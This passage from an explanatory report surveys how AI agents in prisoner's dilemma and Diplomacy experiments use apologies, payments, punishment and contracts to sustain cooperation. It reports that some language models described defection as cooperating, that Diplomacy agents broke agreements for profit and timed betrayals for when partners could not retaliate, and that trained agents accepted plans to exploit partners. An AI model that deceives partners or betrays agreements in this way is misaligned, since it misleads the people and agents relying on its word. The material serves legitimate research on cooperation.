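Some of these failures may have come from confusion about the options. In the game, "Option B" meant cooperation and "Option A" meant defection. Claude and Mistral sometimes proposed that both players choose Option A and described this as cooperating. An agent that then chose Option A did what it had announced, but a partner that relied on the friendly wording could expect Option B.

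### Apologies with compensation

In 480 of the records, an apologising agent could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. Ufeoshi and colleagues counted how often it did so and what followed. These are the results after the apologising agent's one-sided defection, with 30 trials for each model:

| Model | Trials with a payment | Average payment | Payer then cooperated | Partner then cooperated |
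|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% |

The most useful comparison comes from Gemini, which cooperated in all 30 trials. Its partner cooperated in all 8 trials with a payment but in only 4 of the 22 without one. A payment of 5 points leaves both players with a penalty of 5, so it may have removed the partner's reason to retaliate. However, only eight trials included a payment, and Gemini decided when to pay, so researchers would need to assign payments at random to find out whether they caused the partner to cooperate.

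For Claude, mutual cooperation was instead less common in trials with a payment (3 of 14, or 21%) than in trials without one (9 of 16, or 56%). Mistral's payments were even less useful as signals, because it paid every time after defecting, whether or not it then cooperated. After mutual defection it paid 2 points on average, and 70% of those trials ended in mutual defection again.

The payments were also too small to rule out a lie. An agent that tricks its partner into cooperating avoids a penalty of 6 or 8 points, depending on the version of the game, so it would still gain after paying 5. The rules allowed larger payments, but judging by the averages, the models usually made smaller ones.

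### An algorithm that used messages with people

An earlier system linked its messages directly to its plans. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperating with Machines*, developed S#, an algorithm for repeated two-player games. S# starts by computing a set of strategies, called experts, from the rules of the game. It also keeps an aspiration level, which is a running estimate of the average payoff it can achieve. It then repeats four steps:

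1. It sets aside any expert whose best expected payoff is below the aspiration level.
2. It also sets aside experts that do not fit the plan its partner last proposed, unless this would leave none.
3. It picks one of the remaining experts, follows it for m rounds, and sends messages that match that expert's plan.
4. It moves the aspiration level towards the average payoff from those rounds.

The last step uses the formula

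new aspiration = λᵐ × old aspiration + (1 − λᵐ) × average payoff

where λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose that λ = 0.95 and the aspiration level starts at 4, higher than mutual cooperation can provide. After about eight rounds of mutual defection, it falls to 3, and experts that aim for mutual cooperation become eligible. Disappointing results can therefore lead the algorithm to try a fairer plan. In simulations of chicken, an earlier version without messages first tried to exploit a copy of itself and then switched to cooperation when this failed.

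Crandall and colleagues tested S# with people in three studies. In the last one, 66 participants played three games, including the prisoner's dilemma, without knowing whether their partner was a person or a machine. In some games, players could send messages from a fixed list before each round. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#.

Two copies of S# cooperated more than two people. S# normally kept cooperating once both players had started, and its messages came from the plan it was about to follow, so it usually kept its promises. Many people broke off successful cooperation or failed to keep their promises. The researchers estimated that human pairs would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had avoided both mistakes.

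S# was honest because of how its designers built it. A rival could build an algorithm that sent the same messages while planning to defect, so a partner would still need to check whether an agent kept its promises.

### When other players punish broken promises

Players can enforce agreements themselves. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) gave existing Diplomacy agents two ways to negotiate. In one, pairs of players could agree not to attack each other's provinces and supply centres on the next turn. In the other, they agreed on every move that both would make.

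Negotiating agents won up to 2.5 times as often as otherwise identical agents that couldn't communicate when agreements were at first binding. When agents were later allowed to break agreements, those that did so whenever it seemed profitable won two to three times as often as those that always kept their word.

The researchers tried two defences. Some agents stopped negotiating with any player that had broken an agreement. Others punished it for the rest of the game by choosing moves that maximised

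own chance of winning − the offender's chance of winning

Punishment worked better. When most players punished offenders, players that broke agreements at every opportunity won less often than players that kept them. An agent optimised to choose the best moment for betrayal against six punishing agents kept at least 99.7% of its agreements and won only 1% to 2% more often than they did.

When this optimised agent did break an agreement, it usually waited until late in the game, when the others had less power to retaliate. An agent's record of kept promises may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do once its partner can no longer respond. Punishment also harms the punisher, and the harm grows if many players break agreements, so the punishing agents may have a reason to stop.

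These agents never forgave an offender within a game. That deters betrayal, but an accidental breach would start a permanent conflict, as it would with a grim trigger player.

### Contracts that change the payoffs

A contract can remove the reason to defect. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let one reinforcement learning agent propose a transfer of rewards that depends on what the players do. The contract takes effect only if everyone accepts it. Suppose that two players with the standard payoffs agree that a defector must pay 2.5 points to its partner. If both defect, the payments cancel out:

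| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **Player defects** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation now earns more whatever the partner does, as it would with any payment above 2 points. Both players should accept the contract, because rejecting it returns them to a game in which they would earn 1 each. Neither has to make a conciliatory move, since signing carries no risk and each player then benefits from cooperating.

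Agents trained with such contracts learned to cooperate fully in versions of the prisoner's dilemma with two, four and eight players. Agents that could reward each other but couldn't commit to doing so in advance kept defecting, so in this case the commitment made the difference.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that a wide enough choice of contracts leads rational players to the highest total reward if everyone can observe the full state of the game and only one agent makes proposals. But the proposer can take all the gains. At the standard payoffs, it could propose a contract giving it 5 points a round and its partner 1, no more than the partner earned during the feud. The researchers suggest limiting transfers to make the results fairer, although this might lower the total reward.

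*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) uses commitments to actions instead of payments. Each agent proposes its own next move, then sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit. If everyone commits, the environment carries out the proposed moves. Otherwise, each agent acts freely.

A commitment that takes effect only if the partner also commits solves the problem of who goes first, because the partner can't exploit it by defecting. If one player instead binds itself to cooperate whatever happens, its partner earns 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. People in Lindskold and Finch's experiment responded better to an unconditional promise, but neither promise was binding.

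In a prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents learned to propose mutual cooperation and commit to it. Without an agreement, they defected. They also rejected any plan in which they would cooperate while their partner defected, so a hostile partner couldn't exploit them. But they accepted plans in which their partner cooperated and they defected, so they would have exploited a partner that proposed one.

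Zhu and colleagues also tested the training method of Christoffersen and colleagues in their own version of the game, where it ended in mutual defection. They attributed this to the lack of a contract type designed for the game. In Christoffersen and colleagues' experiments, people had chosen what the contracts covered, and the agents decided only the size of the payment.

### Contracts between language models

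Language models can write more of the terms themselves. Wyse and colleagues built a board game in which two players need coloured chips to cross squares, and each usually lacks chips that the other has. One version lets a player promise to use its own chips for its partner's later moves. The player can break this promise after receiving help.

The researchers then let the players negotiate contracts before they moved. In one type, a judge model turned the agreement into structured data, both players approved it, and a program made the payments. In another, the judge read the whole negotiation every turn and decided whether the agreement covered a proposed move. In a third, the players shared the points they earned for reaching the goal. In some settings, contracts improved cooperation more than ordinary trading did, though each pair again consisted of two copies of the same model.

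*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with other ways of supporting cooperation, using six language models that also played against one another. All the models defected in single-round dilemmas. Contracts and mediation were the most effective ways of supporting cooperation. Under mediation, players can let a third party choose their moves according to a published plan, such as cooperating if both players have handed over control and defecting otherwise. Repeating the game helped much less when partners varied.

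These methods differ mainly in what they assume about enforcement:

| Method | What the players agree on | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues, non-binding version | Their next moves | Punishment by other players |
| Christoffersen and colleagues | Payments that depend on actions | The environment transfers rewards |
| Zhu and colleagues | Their next moves | The environment carries out the moves |
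| Wyse and colleagues, structured contract | Who pays for which square | A program makes the payments |
| Wyse and colleagues, contract in ordinary language | Who pays for which square | A judge model interprets the agreement |
| Tewolde and colleagues, mediation | Handing over the choice of move | A trusted third party acts for them |

A company that runs a marketplace for AI agents could provide most of these forms of enforcement. Two rival states usually can't use them, because neither would trust an outside system to control its forces or money. The states would have to rely on punishment, costly signals, or a record of kept promises.

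### How these messages compare with Osgood's announcements

Osgood designed his method for rivals with no one to enforce an agreement, and some of the apologies from GPT-5.5 and Gemini resembled one of its announced steps. In these apologies, the models acknowledged a defection, proposed mutual cooperation and then cooperated without waiting for their partner. But none of the apology trials followed a schedule of increasingly large steps. Each trial had one exchange of messages and one choice between full cooperation and full defection, so a partner could not test a promise on a minor issue before risking more.

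Agents can make cheap talk believable with a smaller sacrifice if they start with small cooperative steps and gradually increase them. In the ten-issue version of the prisoner's dilemma, an initiator that announces cooperation on one issue and keeps its word loses 0.1 points in every round in which its partner does not respond. If the partner would respond by cooperating on all ten issues, a liar could gain 4 points in one round, so the initiator would have to keep its promise for 40 unanswered rounds to give up as much. If the partner would respond on only one issue, a liar could gain just 0.4 points, and the initiator would give up as much in four unanswered rounds. Each side can then risk a little more as the other keeps more of its promises.
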